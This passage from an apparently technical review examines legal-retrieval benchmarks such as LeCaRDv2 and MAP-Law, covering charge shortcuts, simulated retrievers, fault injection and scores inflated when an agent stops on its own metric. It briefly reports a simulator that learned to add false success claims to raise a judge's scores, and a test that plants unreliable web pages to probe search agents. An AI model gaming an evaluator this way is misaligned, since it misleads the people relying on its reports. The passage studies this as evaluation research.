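| CAIL2022 | 40 | 0.7638 | 0.8314 | 0.8511 | 77.4% |

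On LeCaRDv2, the charge rule did almost exactly as well as KELLER, the best trained system. The confidence interval for the closure runs from 86.9% to 114.3%, so the two may still differ. On LeCaRDv1, KELLER was reliably better than the rule.

Liu and colleagues class CAIL2022 as a failure for the charge rule because the rule closed less than 80% of the gap. However, they set this cut-off during the analysis, and the benchmark has only 40 queries. The rule also beat KELLER there and lost only to Qwen3-8B-Reranker. It would be fairer to say that charge explains less of the score on CAIL2022 than on other benchmarks, not that it explains little.

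The relevance labels show the same gradient without involving any retrieval system. On all three benchmarks, about 97% to 98% of judgments with the same charge as the query count as relevant. Among judgments with a different charge, the share is 22% on LeCaRDv2, 49% on LeCaRDv1 and 56% on CAIL2022. Knowing the charge is therefore most useful on LeCaRDv2.

A real system would have to predict the charge. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this, using cases from LeCaRDv2. It identified 92.5% of the charges correctly on that benchmark, and ranking by its predictions closed 76.6% of the gap. On LeCaRDv1, its accuracy fell to 36.3%, and ranking by its predictions closed 6.6% of the gap. Because the classifier was so inaccurate on LeCaRDv1, this result doesn't show that charge matters less there.

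### What remains within the same charge

The researchers also asked whether KELLER does anything beyond sorting judgments by charge. They compared it with BM25 on candidates that all had the same charge as the query, where the charge can't help with the ranking. KELLER's advantage fell from 0.103 to 0.026. (BM25 scored 0.775 in this comparison, so the starting gap was smaller than in the table.)

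On LeCaRDv2, KELLER's remaining advantage is 0.026, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.043, so it does seem to distinguish between cases of the same offence. This is about a quarter of its original advantage, the part that the definition of relevance does not explain. The corresponding figures for LeCaRDv1 and CAIL2022 were 0.014 and −0.018, neither clearly different from zero.

Ranking by charge also makes it easier to miss relevant judgments with a different charge from the query. On LeCaRDv1, 42.3% of the relevant judgments are of this kind. KELLER put 65.9% of the relevant judgments with the same charge in its top ten, but only 26.4% of those with a different one. BM25 treated the two groups almost equally, at 36.8% and 37.6%. A lawyer who relies on a charge-based ranking for an ordinary theft case could miss a judgment in which a theft became a robbery because the thief used violence to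 escape, even though it may be a useful precedent.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless do not call the benchmarks invalid. A lawyer with an injury case usually wants other injury cases, so a good search system should take the charge into account, and LeCaRDv2's guide openly requires the elements to match. The effect varies between benchmarks, and on LeCaRDv2 some skill remains after the charge is held constant. Nor do they claim that KELLER or any other system merely matches charges. When they replaced the names of offences in the text with a placeholder, the five main systems' scores on LeCaRDv2 barely changed, although the facts could still reveal the charge.

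A high score on LeCaRDv2 is weak evidence of legal reasoning beyond recognizing the offence. MAP-Law may allow a similar shortcut, because its rule-based controller takes its search terms from the template and the scoring program relies on overlapping text. That controller fully covered most of the cases without a language model, so much of its success may come from the template.

### The case for using templates

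A template is often better than a language model's unstated criteria because a lawyer can check it directly. A labour lawyer can read the four-line dismissal list in a minute, notice that the union is missing and add a line. Without a written list, the lawyer has to work out from the model's answers which elements it left out. Templates are also easy to update. The Supreme People's Court repealed a paragraph of its 2020 interpretation in 2025, and a benchmark builder could handle such a change by editing any template that relied on the repealed paragraph.

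An explicit list also makes mistakes easier to trace. If the final advice is wrong, a reviewer can use MAP-Law's log to check whether the error came from the list, the search or the matching.

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to keep these errors apart, so they gave every controller the same lists. They accept that a real product would need templates from experts, rules for each jurisdiction or another component that spots the issues.

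A checklist causes less trouble when it isn't used for scoring. In *LegalGraphRAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each article of criminal law a checklist, which an AI agent uses to decide whether the article fits the facts. They then score the system on whether it predicts the right charges, so a checklist that wrongly rules out an article is likely to lower the score. SPEC takes its checklists from official guidance, and its score also depends on the final decision about the claim.

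### Testing how much depends on the list

The MAP-Law paper reports results only with its fixed templates, so it doesn't show how much they contribute. A few fairly cheap experiments could.

The most useful would bring in a second expert. A lawyer who has not seen the original template, $A$, would write another, $B$, from the law. Let $s(X, Y)$ be a system's coverage when it receives template $X$ and the program scores it with template $Y$. MAP-Law reports $s(A, A)$. The drop to $s(A, B)$ shows how much of the score depends on using the same list for both jobs:

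$$\text{dependence} = s(A, A) - s(A, B)$$

If $A$ has the four lines above and $B$ adds protected employees and the union, a system that covers only the original four would score 1.00 under $A$ and 0.67 under $B$. Some differences between the lists would be harmless, such as when one lawyer splits the ground for dismissal into two lines and the other keeps it as one. The two lawyers should therefore mark which differences could change the outcome of a case. The builder should also check whether the systems rank the same under both lists.

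Deleting an element is a more direct test. The researcher removes the union element from the system's list but keeps it in the answer key, then runs pairs of cases that differ only in whether the company told its union. A system that gives both clerks the same advice has relied on the list to identify the issue. MAP-Law's controller would probably fail, because it directs its searches at the elements on its map. An agent that could add its own elements would be more likely to pass.

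The opposite test adds a condition that the law doesn't contain. Escher and colleagues mention, as a real example, that Colorado's benefits system asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appears in none of the rules. If a program reports that an invented element has legal support, its matching is too generous. If the agent correctly finds no support, it may still waste searches on that element or stop with less than full coverage. Either the wasted searches or the incomplete coverage would show that the template controls the agent's behaviour.

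Holding out a case type tests whether the method works beyond the templates its designers had in mind. After they finished the system, someone else would write the list of elements and the cases for a new kind of dispute. An unrelated topic would make a cleaner test than overtime. Overtime would be convenient because MAP-Law has a template for it but no overtime cases among its fifty, but the worked example in the earlier version of the paper was about overtime.

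Finally, a language model could write the list. MAP-Law's code already includes a prompt for identifying the issues, the elements and one to three pieces of missing evidence for each element. If $M$ is the model's list, researchers could compare $s(M, B)$ with $s(A, B)$, using the second lawyer's list to score both. They should also count the elements that the model invents, since a list that includes almost everything could have high coverage.

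## Checking the simulated retriever

A complete list of elements is useful only if the agent can find the law on each one. If the simulated retriever returns the right provision for every request, the score can measure how well the agent uses the law, but not whether the agent would have found it. How much this matters depends on how the simulated retriever works and how often real legal search fails.

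### Four ways to supply the law

The simplest way to simulate a retriever is to choose its results in advance. Hou, Weller and colleagues (2024) did this in *CLERC*, a benchmark built from US federal judgments. They asked models to write a paragraph of a judgment and supplied passages from the cases that the real paragraph cited. With these passages, GPT-4o reproduced about 90% of the paragraph's citations, compared with 3% without them. Prepared results can test how a model uses the right law but not how well it searches, because every result is relevant by design. MAP-Law's small simulated corpus seems close to this approach.

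Researchers can also run a real search algorithm over a frozen collection, a fixed copy of some legal texts. For example, *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) uses 4,876 passages from a handbook on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. With this method, the search can fail to find the right text, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. But a frozen collection does not reflect later changes in the law, and a small one contains few texts that the search could rank above the right one.

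A language model can also imitate a search engine by writing the results itself. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to do this for search and six other kinds of environment. The tester can instruct such a model to hide the answer or return only part of it, to test how an agent reacts to a bad search. However, the model may also invent the law it returns.

Live legal search is the only one of these set-ups that tests the product a lawyer would use. Magesh and colleagues, for example, pasted their questions into the chat windows of commercial research tools. But nobody outside the company that runs the tool can see exactly what the search passed to the model, or run the same test again next year.

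### What real legal search gets wrong

Magesh and colleagues ran their audit in the spring of 2024, so it tested what is now an older generation of tools. They publicly registered 202 questions before running them and graded every answer by hand. A second grader checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

They also compared the false answers with the documents each tool had retrieved, to infer what had gone wrong. The table shows, for each tool, the share of false answers that each cause contributed to. Some false answers had several causes.

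| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly about the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A benchmark with correct and current prepared results would remove most of the problems in the top two rows. It would therefore overstate the accuracy of Lexis+ AI more than that of Westlaw, whose errors came mostly from reasoning. The questions were deliberately hard, so the error rates do not estimate how often the tools failed in everyday use.

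Real legal search can fail in several ways that a simulated retriever usually leaves out:

- It can miss the relevant text. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a claim over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was really about negligence.
- It can return law that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI described a Californian decision as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.
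- It can return law from the wrong place. A search for a dismissed employee in Beijing might find Jiangsu's stricter rule on notifying a union. This can't happen if the collection covers only one jurisdiction.
- Near-duplicates can fill the results. Courts restate common rules in many judgments, so ten results may give one rule ten times and nothing on the other elements. Provisions can also have confusingly similar names, like the two Articles 44 behind the apparent mistake in MAP-Law's worked example.
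- A provision may make sense only with another one that it refers to, which the search did not return.
- The question and the authority may share few words, or share the wrong ones. Asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term.
- The results can change. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing even during their study.

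### Finding the right text among a million others

In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built two tests to measure how often ordinary search algorithms find the right authority. One has about 3,000 bar-exam questions and a collection of 857,000 passages, mostly from US judgments. A law student researched the historical exam questions by hand and recorded a passage that supported each answer. The other test has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law and a collection of 1.8 million state statutes. Legally trained researchers had already looked up the answers for an existing database.

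The table gives recall in the first ten results, which is the share of all relevant texts that appear among those ten. BM25 is the keyword formula from the previous section, and E5-large-v2 compares numerical representations of meaning. Natural Questions is a general benchmark of everyday questions.

| Test | BM25 | E5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Housing, at least one relevant statute found | 40.8% | 50.6% |
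| Housing, every relevant statute found | 18.3% | 24.4% |
| Cited cases from Hou and colleagues | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| Natural Questions | 40.4% | 68.7% |

Part of the difficulty is that questions and their authorities use different words. A bar-exam question, for example, describes particular people and events, while the passage that answers it states a general rule. Zheng and colleagues scored the overlap in wording between each question and its authority from 0 to 1, giving rare words more weight. The average was 0.07 for the bar exam and 0.09 for housing, compared with 0.27 for Natural Questions.

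The researchers had GPT-3.5 identify the legal issues and suggest rules that might apply, then added this text to the query. E5-large-v2's recall on the bar exam rose by 8.9 points, which more than doubled it, but only to about 16%. The gain on housing was 2.2 points, and the largest retriever they tested did not gain at all. A simulated retriever that responds to the name of an element makes this analysis unnecessary, although it may be most of the work for a real client.

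The bar-exam figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each question has one labelled passage, but other passages in the collection may state the same rule, and a search that finds one of those instead counts as a failure. The retrievers are also several years old. However, the housing test is easier than real research in one respect. The researchers limited each search to the correct state, so it could not return a statute from the wrong one.

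The test by Hou and colleagues is older and uses a different kind of question. They took 2,851 passages of about 300 words from federal judgments, removed a citation from the middle of each, and tested whether search methods could find the cited case among 1.84 million others. BM25, the best method without special training, ranked the right case in its first thousand results 48.3% of the time. A model trained on legal examples raised this to 68.5%. Few lawyers would read a thousand cases, however, and the trained model ranked the right case in the first ten only 23.2% of the time.

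These passages share about as much wording with the cited cases as questions in Natural Questions share with their answers, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Judgments are long, and often only a small part is relevant. The judge could also have cited another case for the same point.

Citations are a risky guide to relevance. Butler and Butler give the example of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman fell ill from ginger beer that contained a decomposed snail. Courts around the world cite it on points unrelated to snails. Butler and Butler are criticizing datasets that pair the facts of one case with the authorities that lawyers cited in it. Their criticism applies less to Hou and colleagues, whose queries include the text around the citation.

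### How much a bad search costs

Butler and Butler wanted to know how much of a system's success depends on its search and how much on its language model. They wrote 100 questions on Victorian criminal law, wording them as differently as possible from the passages that answered them, and ran every combination of three retrievers and two language models. One of their measures was groundedness, the share of answers that the retrieved passages support, whether or not those passages are relevant.

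| Language model | Retriever | Labelled passage found | Answer correct | Answer grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 73% | 82% |

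The choice of retriever had a statistically significant effect on correctness, changing it by up to 20 points. The choice of language model changed it by at most 2 points, and that effect was not statistically significant. Two widely used retrievers missed the labelled passage for almost half the questions, even though they had fewer than 5,000 passages to search.

The paper's conclusion that retrieval sets the upper limit on the performance of many legal AI systems is too strong for this experiment. With Text Embedding 3 Large, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 questions correctly although the search had found only 52 of the labelled passages. At least 25 correct answers must therefore have come from other passages or from the model's memory. Butler and Butler founded the company that makes Kanon 2 Embedder, the best-performing retriever. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own, though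 Butler and Butler report that their own review found the grading 99% accurate. They have published the data and code for others to check.

The experiment gives some idea of what has changed since the 2024 audit, though the two studies are not directly comparable. Averaged over the three retrievers, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave unsupported answers 5.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 11.3%, while the audit found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. In the audit, Magesh and colleagues counted any false statement about the law as a hallucination, whereas Butler and Butler counted only answers that went beyond the retrieved text. The audit also covered all of US law rather than one handbook.

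Better search does not always lead to better answers. Zheng and colleagues found that giving a small model, Llama 3 8B, the correct passage improved its accuracy by only 20%. If a better retriever finds the right passage in an extra 10% of cases, the most they would expect is

$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02,$$

or a 2% improvement in the answers.

GPT-4o-mini scored 68.5% on the housing questions when given legal rules that GPT-3.5 had generated from memory, without any search, and 71.7% when given real statutes. A yes-or-no question can therefore make guessed law look almost as good as real law. To test whether the search worked, a benchmark has to check the sources as well as the answer.

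### Provisions that refer to other provisions

Suppose someone asks who recovers the costs when a Polish police officer fails to complete a training course through their own fault. The answer is in a provision under which the police recover their costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", but only paragraph 4(1) mentions the officer's fault. A search engine that indexes each paragraph separately will probably rank paragraph 4(1) first and may never return the provision that contains the answer.

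In *CRAwLeR*, a thesis from the IT University of Copenhagen, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) built a test from questions about Danish and Polish statutes. A program found provisions that refer to other provisions, and a language model wrote a question about each that should require both texts to answer. The researchers discarded every question for which ordinary search put the answer in its first ten results. After a language model checked the rest, only 300 of 4,299 Polish questions and 158 of 3,111 Danish ones remained.

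The best method tested had a language model read the whole statute and add a short description to each paragraph before indexing. It found the answer in the first ten results for 59% of the Polish questions and 55% of the Danish ones. Using a smaller model to write the descriptions lowered these figures to 42% and 40%, but a weaker retriever hardly changed them. In the questions checked by hand, the provision referred to often ranked above the one with the answer.

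The researchers had already removed the questions that ordinary search could solve, so ordinary search necessarily scores zero on this test. The failure rates therefore show that cross-references can cause a search engine to fail, but not how often this happens in practice.

Jalocha and Michelsen discuss the validity of their own test unusually carefully. They read 28 questions in each language and judged that 22 of the Polish and 24 of the Danish ones worked as intended. They also acknowledge several limitations, including their own lack of legal expertise. The answer is always in the provision that contains the reference, never in the one it points to. More than 80% of the questions involve only one other provision, and none follows a longer chain of references. The collection contains few statutes, and a system might sometimes find the answer from other clues in the text. Because they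 claim to measure only the use of cross-references, these limitations are easier to assess than they would be in a test of legal search in general.

A prepared snippet can easily hide this problem, because a benchmark builder who summarizes a provision will tend to resolve its references.

### When all five searches have to work

Recall figures usually describe one search at a time, but a claim can fail for lack of a single element. Suppose a claim has five elements, each needs one authority, and the agent finds each authority independently with probability $p$. The chance that it finds all five is

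$$P(\text{all five}) = p^5.$$

| Chance of finding each authority | All five found, independent misses | All five found, misses always together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 70% |

If a case requires five authorities and a retriever finds each one 90% of the time, with independent misses, it will miss at least one in about four out of ten cases. Average element coverage would not show this, because it would still be about 0.90. To find all five in 95% of cases, the agent needs to find each one about 99% of the time.

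Misses are rarely independent in practice. The agent may miss several authorities in the same case if the database has no local regulations or the agent has misunderstood the dispute. The misses are then concentrated in fewer cases, so more cases are complete. In the extreme case, where the agent finds either all five authorities or none, a 90% success rate per authority leaves 90% of cases complete.

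Most collections of cases probably lie somewhere in between. For example, half the cases might be easy, with every authority found, while in the other half the agent finds each authority with probability 0.80. The average is still 0.90, and the share of complete cases is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.80^5 \approx 0.66.$$

The same average recall could mean that results are complete in 59%, 66% or 90% of cases. Researchers should therefore report the share of complete cases directly instead of calculating it from the average. They should also report it for each type of case, since a firm that handles only the hard half would have complete results in 33% of its cases.

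Correlation between repeated searches has the opposite effect, because it makes a second attempt less likely to help. If each search finds an authority 70% of the time and a second attempt is independent of the first, two attempts find it 91% of the time, and the chance of finding all five authorities rises from 17% to 62%. But if the first search failed because the client's words don't appear in the statute, repeating it in similar words will probably fail too. This matters a great deal when testing a controller that decides whether to search again, because a simulated retriever that usually succeeds by the second attempt can't show whether the controller can rephrase a failed search.

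### Comparing a simulator with the real thing

The most direct way to check a simulated tool is to record what the real one does and see whether the simulator does the same. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for Lark, a workplace app with messages and calendars. They used 50 recorded requests to its 14 tools; half the requests had succeeded and half had failed. For each request, they restored the simulator to the state the real app had been in, so that a missing contact or calendar entry could not make the simulator's response differ from the real one.

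The researchers compared two simulators written by a language model. The model wrote the first from the app's documentation alone, and the second from the documentation and a large collection of real requests and responses, including requests the researchers had deliberately made invalid. The first simulator succeeded or failed in the same way as the real app 58% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The second did so 94% of the time, and the text of its responses was also much closer to the real app's.

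Someone who builds a legal retriever from a general idea of how a database works is in much the same position as the model that had only the documentation. The simulator rejected 13 of the 25 requests that the real app had accepted and accepted 8 of the 25 that the app had rejected. Because it erred in both directions, simply lowering its scores would not have corrected them.

Search is probably harder to simulate than a calendar, which follows fairly strict rules. *Qwen-AgentWorld* supports this with a test of how well language models could predict the real output of seven kinds of environment, using 2,170 recorded steps. A language model judge compared each prediction with the real output and scored the prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The best average score for search was 37.8 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for software engineering and 70.1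 for general tool use. Across the environments, predictions scored lowest on factual accuracy.

The benchmark used web search, where content changes constantly, so a prediction could differ from the recorded page and still be useful. The scores are therefore not error rates. But factual accuracy is the most important quality in a legal test, because an invented article of a statute is wrong however realistic it looks.

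The researchers also found that a fidelity score can mislead. During training, their simulator began to add claims that an operation had succeeded, which raised the judge's scores without making the output more faithful. They countered this partly by checking some outputs with fixed rules. They also set different standards for different kinds of content. For example, a file's contents must match exactly, while a timestamp only has to be plausible.

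A legal benchmark could combine the two approaches. The builder would record a few hundred real searches, run the same queries in the simulator, and compare the first ten results from each:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|R_{\text{real}} \cap R_{\text{simulated}}|}{10}$$

The simulator should match the real database's wording of a statute exactly, though the order of results could vary a little. The builder should also compare how often the simulator and the database return repealed law, law from another jurisdiction, or nothing useful, because their results could overlap heavily even if the simulator leaves out the database's mistakes. Running the real search twice, a month apart, would show how much difference to expect from ordinary changes in the database.

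### The case for simulating search

A simulated retriever can still be the right choice when the question is about the agent. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument for tests of how agents respond to unreliable web pages. A live test measures the agent and the search engine together. If nothing goes wrong, the agent may have handled bad pages well, or the search may not have returned any. Live results also change, so two agents tested on different days may not face the same test.

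Dong and colleagues save the results of a real web search, add one unreliable page, and compare the agent's answer with its answer to the same question without that page. In one set-up, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers 90.5% of the time with the page and 1.2% without it. Almost all of the difference must come from how the agent handled the page. They warn that these figures measure susceptibility in a controlled test and do not estimate how often agents fail in the real world.

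The argument works better for finding faults in an agent than for choosing one. In Butler and Butler's experiment, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally grounded with the best retriever, but GPT-5.2 fell 9 and 10 points behind with the two weaker ones. A test with perfect search results would probably have missed this difference, and a firm with a mediocre database would have discovered it only after buying the system. Agents are therefore worth testing with bad search results as well as good ones.

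### Breaking the search on purpose

Engineers often test a system by introducing faults deliberately, which they call fault injection. The method suits legal search because the researcher knows exactly what is wrong with each result. Consider the clerk in the previous section, whose employer never notified the union, and suppose that a good answer needs five provisions of China's Labour Contract Law, including Article 43 on the union. A researcher could make the search worse in steps:

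| Fault | Small step | Larger step |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Leave Article 43 out of the first search only | Leave it out of every search, then remove a second and third provision |
| Corrupt | Change the notice period in one result, while another gives the correct one | Change it in every result, or substitute another province's rule |
| Outdate | Return a repealed rule marked with the date of its repeal | Return the same rule without the date |

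The agent can recover from the smaller faults by searching again for Article 43, noticing that two results disagree, or reading the repeal date. With some of the larger faults, the best it can do is warn the client that something may be missing or need checking. If every result gives the same wrong notice period, the agent may have no way to notice, and it would be unfair to penalize it for failing to report the error.

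The test itself could go like this:

1. Run every case with correct results. Set aside those that the agent gets wrong, since a fault can't reveal much about them.
2. Add one fault at a time, keeping the client's facts and the other results the same. Repeat each run, because a language model may respond differently the next time.
3. Record whether the agent searched again, questioned the source, warned the client or changed its answer. Keep these separate, since an agent may express a doubt and then ignore it.
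4. Check the citations. A model may know Article 43 from its training and give the right answer even though the search never returned it.
5. Count false alarms in the runs with correct results. An agent that warns every client about missing law will catch every fault and be useless.
6. Plot the results against the number of faults, and combine different kinds of fault only after testing each alone.

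Step 3 matters because a model that can recognize a bad source may still rely on it. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to screen search results, it caught 44% of the unreliable pages. When it acted as a search agent, it often relied on such pages, and a reminder in its instructions to be careful made little difference.

The most important number is probably the rate of silent failures, the share of runs in which the agent gives a wrong answer without any warning:

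$$\text{silent failure rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers without a warning}}{\text{all runs with the fault}}$$

Two agents could both give wrong answers in 30% of the runs with a missing provision. If one warns the client every time and the other never does, a lawyer who checks the answers would much prefer the first.

MAP-Law's controller would probably respond very differently to a missing provision than to a repealed rule or a statute with a wrong number. If the search stops returning a provision, an element stays open and coverage falls, which can trigger another search. But the controller's text matching relies on shared wording. A repealed rule may contain almost the same words as its replacement, and a statute with one wrong number is nearly identical to the correct text. In either case, coverage could stay at 1.000 while the advice became wrong.

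## Checking the score, the baselines and the sample size

If a wrong statute can leave coverage at 1.000, the scoring needs checking as well as the search. In MAP-Law, the agent stops when its own coverage score is high enough, and that score is also the published result. The score comes from a simple comparison of words, and some of the baselines cannot score above zero. The fifty cases are also much less varied than a reader would expect from a sample of that size.

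### One number with two jobs

Coverage guides the MAP-Law agent through both the stopping rule and the language model's prompt, and Cheng and colleagues report final coverage as their main result. An agent that stops when its measured coverage reaches a set level will usually finish near that level, even if the measure is wrong.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes the same problem in search systems that use one procedure both to rank the results and to grade the ranking. It calls the outcome an "artificially perfect evaluation", since people might still judge the results to be poor. It advises against scoring a system with a procedure that may also be part of the system. According to *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which scores written reports against lists of questions and answers, this overlap can arise by accident, just because the system and the scorer share a model or a similar prompt. *Re-Rankers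 as Relevance Judges* (2026) points out that many studies warn about the problem but few have measured it, so it is unclear how much it usually inflates scores.

MAP-Law's coverage figures are still somewhat informative. The rule-based controller also aimed for high coverage but made no progress in eleven cases, so a high score isn't automatic. The figures show which controllers can meet the scoring program's criteria, but not whether a lawyer would be satisfied with the results.

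Lawyers have met a similar problem in e-discovery, where they search large collections for documents relevant to a lawsuit and have to decide when they have found enough. A common method is to label a random sample in advance, check after each batch how much of the sample's relevant material has turned up, and stop the first time this share reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this method stops too early on average. In their simplest example, all $N$ documents are relevant, the target is half of them, and the sample contains $n$ documents. The expected share found is then

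$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1} \cdot \frac{N+1}{N}.$$

With a sample of ten from a large collection, this is about 45%, although the estimate is 50% whenever the search stops. Repeated checking causes the bias, because the search ends the first time the sample happens to look good enough. The shortfall is modest and easy to fix, since Lewis and colleagues' corrected rule requires at most one more relevant document from the sample. But their example assumes correct labels, and MAP-Law's labels come from a program that can be wrong.

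### What word overlap can credit

MAP-Law's matcher, the part of the program that links texts to elements, relies on shared wording. Suppose an element is "the employer notified the labour union before the dismissal", and the search returns the Beijing ruling that an employer without a union need not notify one. The matcher could link the two because they share almost every important word, even though the ruling doesn't show whether this employer notified anyone. It could also wrongly reject a text that supports the element in different words.

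The published results suggest that matching may partly explain the eleven cases where the rule-based controller failed. By the seventh round, the controller had collected 21 texts per case. The program linked every text to at least one element, yet it counted no element as covered. Both results can be correct, because coverage also depends on the client's facts and a link may give only partial support. But they don't show whether the controller found the wrong law, lacked a fact, or found useful law that the program undervalued. Cheng and colleagues mention both the choice of actions and the matching of evidence as possible causes.

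The controller received 21 texts over seven rounds, or three per round. A statute search returns up to three texts and a case search up to two, so the controller probably searched the statutes every time and never tried the cases.

### Correcting for the matcher's mistakes

If someone measures how often the matcher is wrong, a standard formula can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers, but it works for any program that says yes or no. It needs two figures. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of truly supported elements that the program counts as supported. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of unsupported elements that it correctly leaves open. If true coverage is $\theta$, the measured coverage $p$ will on average be

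$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Nobody has published these figures for MAP-Law's matcher, so the following numbers are only an illustration. A matcher based on word overlap might rarely miss real support but often accept texts that are merely on the right topic. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.50. A measured coverage of 0.85, the level at which the agent may stop, then corresponds to

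$$\theta = \frac{0.85 + 0.50 - 1}{0.50 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.35}{0.48} \approx 0.73.$$

Out of 100 elements, about 73 have real support, and the program credits nearly all of them. It also credits about half of the other 27, which brings the total to 85. With these error rates, the program overstates coverage on average whenever true coverage is below about 0.96.

The correction has its own uncertainty. Suppose the test contains 200 independent elements, and lawyers have labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported ones to measure the matcher's errors. One of Lee and colleagues' variance formulas then gives a 95% interval for true coverage of about 0.60 to 0.85. More labels or a better matcher would narrow the interval.

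Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Here it is 0.48, so a one-point error in the measured coverage becomes an error of about two points in the corrected coverage. The corrected coverage also depends on the assumed specificity, and would be 0.66 if the specificity were 0.40 instead of 0.50, or 0.78 if it were 0.60.

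Comparisons between systems are even riskier, because the matcher may make different mistakes on different systems' texts. Suppose one controller scores 0.85 and another 0.80. If specificity is 0.50 for the first controller's texts but 0.80 for the second's, the corrected figures are 0.73 and 0.77, and the order reverses. This could plausibly happen in MAP-Law, where a language model can see the list of elements when it writes the queries, and those queries may retrieve texts that repeat the elements' wording. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data, where applying the same correction to two models on a biology test gave a negative difference with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. A MAP-Law correction would therefore need labelled texts from each controller.

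*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of a careful correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the researchers used these figures to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole papers, since pairs from the same paper are related. The correction assumes that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

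### Why stopping on the score makes it worse

The formula assumes that the program judges each element once, but a MAP-Law agent gets several attempts. The agent can search again and fix the mistake if the program wrongly leaves an element open, but it never returns to an element wrongly marked as supported. Further searching therefore reduces the number of elements wrongly left open and increases the number wrongly marked as supported.

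Suppose half of the texts that the search returns actually support the element, and the error rates are the same as before. After one search for each element, true coverage is 0.50 and measured coverage is 0.74. If the agent instead keeps searching for each element until the program accepts a text, measured coverage rises to 1.00, but true coverage rises only to about two-thirds. The extra searches improve the evidence, but they also widen the gap between measured and true coverage from 0.24 to about 0.33.

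The worst case is an element that no text in the collection supports. If the matcher's mistakes are independent, such an element has a 50% chance of passing after one search, 75% after two and 88% after three. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) similarly found that when a program writes code repeatedly until it passes an imperfect set of tests, more attempts cannot lower the chance that an accepted answer is wrong.

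This also means that the formula can't correct MAP-Law's perfect score afterwards. Entering 1.00 gives a true coverage of 1.04, which is impossible. The final coverage has to be measured with a judge that wasn't used to decide when to stop.

### Baselines that could not score

The fixed-round baselines and the version without a map scored zero only because they keep no record of each element's status, so those zeros mean little. All three fixed-round baselines had an evidence validity coverage of 1.000, which means the program linked every text they found to something on the list but still gave them no coverage. The version without a map had an evidence validity coverage of 0.600.

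Cheng and colleagues recommend a remedy, which is to match every system's texts to the elements afterwards. A researcher would save all the texts that each system retrieved, remove the system's name, and have the same people or program decide which elements each text supports. Coverage would then be measured the same way for every system. The fixed seven-round baseline collected 900 texts over the fifty cases and the DeepSeek controller collected 354, but many of these should be duplicates because all the systems search one small collection. Each distinct text would need only one judgement for each element.

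The matcher that guided the agent should not also score the results. The map-based controllers searched until their results passed the matcher, whereas the baselines got no feedback from it, so its errors would tend to favour the controllers. Every system should also receive the same facts from the client, because coverage depends on them.

The result could change the paper's main comparison. The three-round baseline used about as many rounds and texts as the DeepSeek controller. If the baseline found support for most of the elements, the map would have done little to improve coverage or to reduce the number of rounds or texts. If the baseline found support for only half, the case for the map would be much stronger than it is when the baseline automatically scores zero. Any such comparison should report the number of texts alongside coverage, since a system that returned the whole collection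 would cover everything.

### Fifty cases, seven types

The comparison with the rule-based controller is fairer, but it rests on fewer independent observations than it seems to. The controller's score depends entirely on the type of dispute:

| Type of dispute | Cases | Coverage, fixed rules | Rounds, fixed rules | Rounds, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | 11 | 1.000 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
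| Work injury | 10 | 1.000 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Wage arrears | 10 | 1.000 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Social insurance | 8 | 0.000 | 7.00 | 2.62 |
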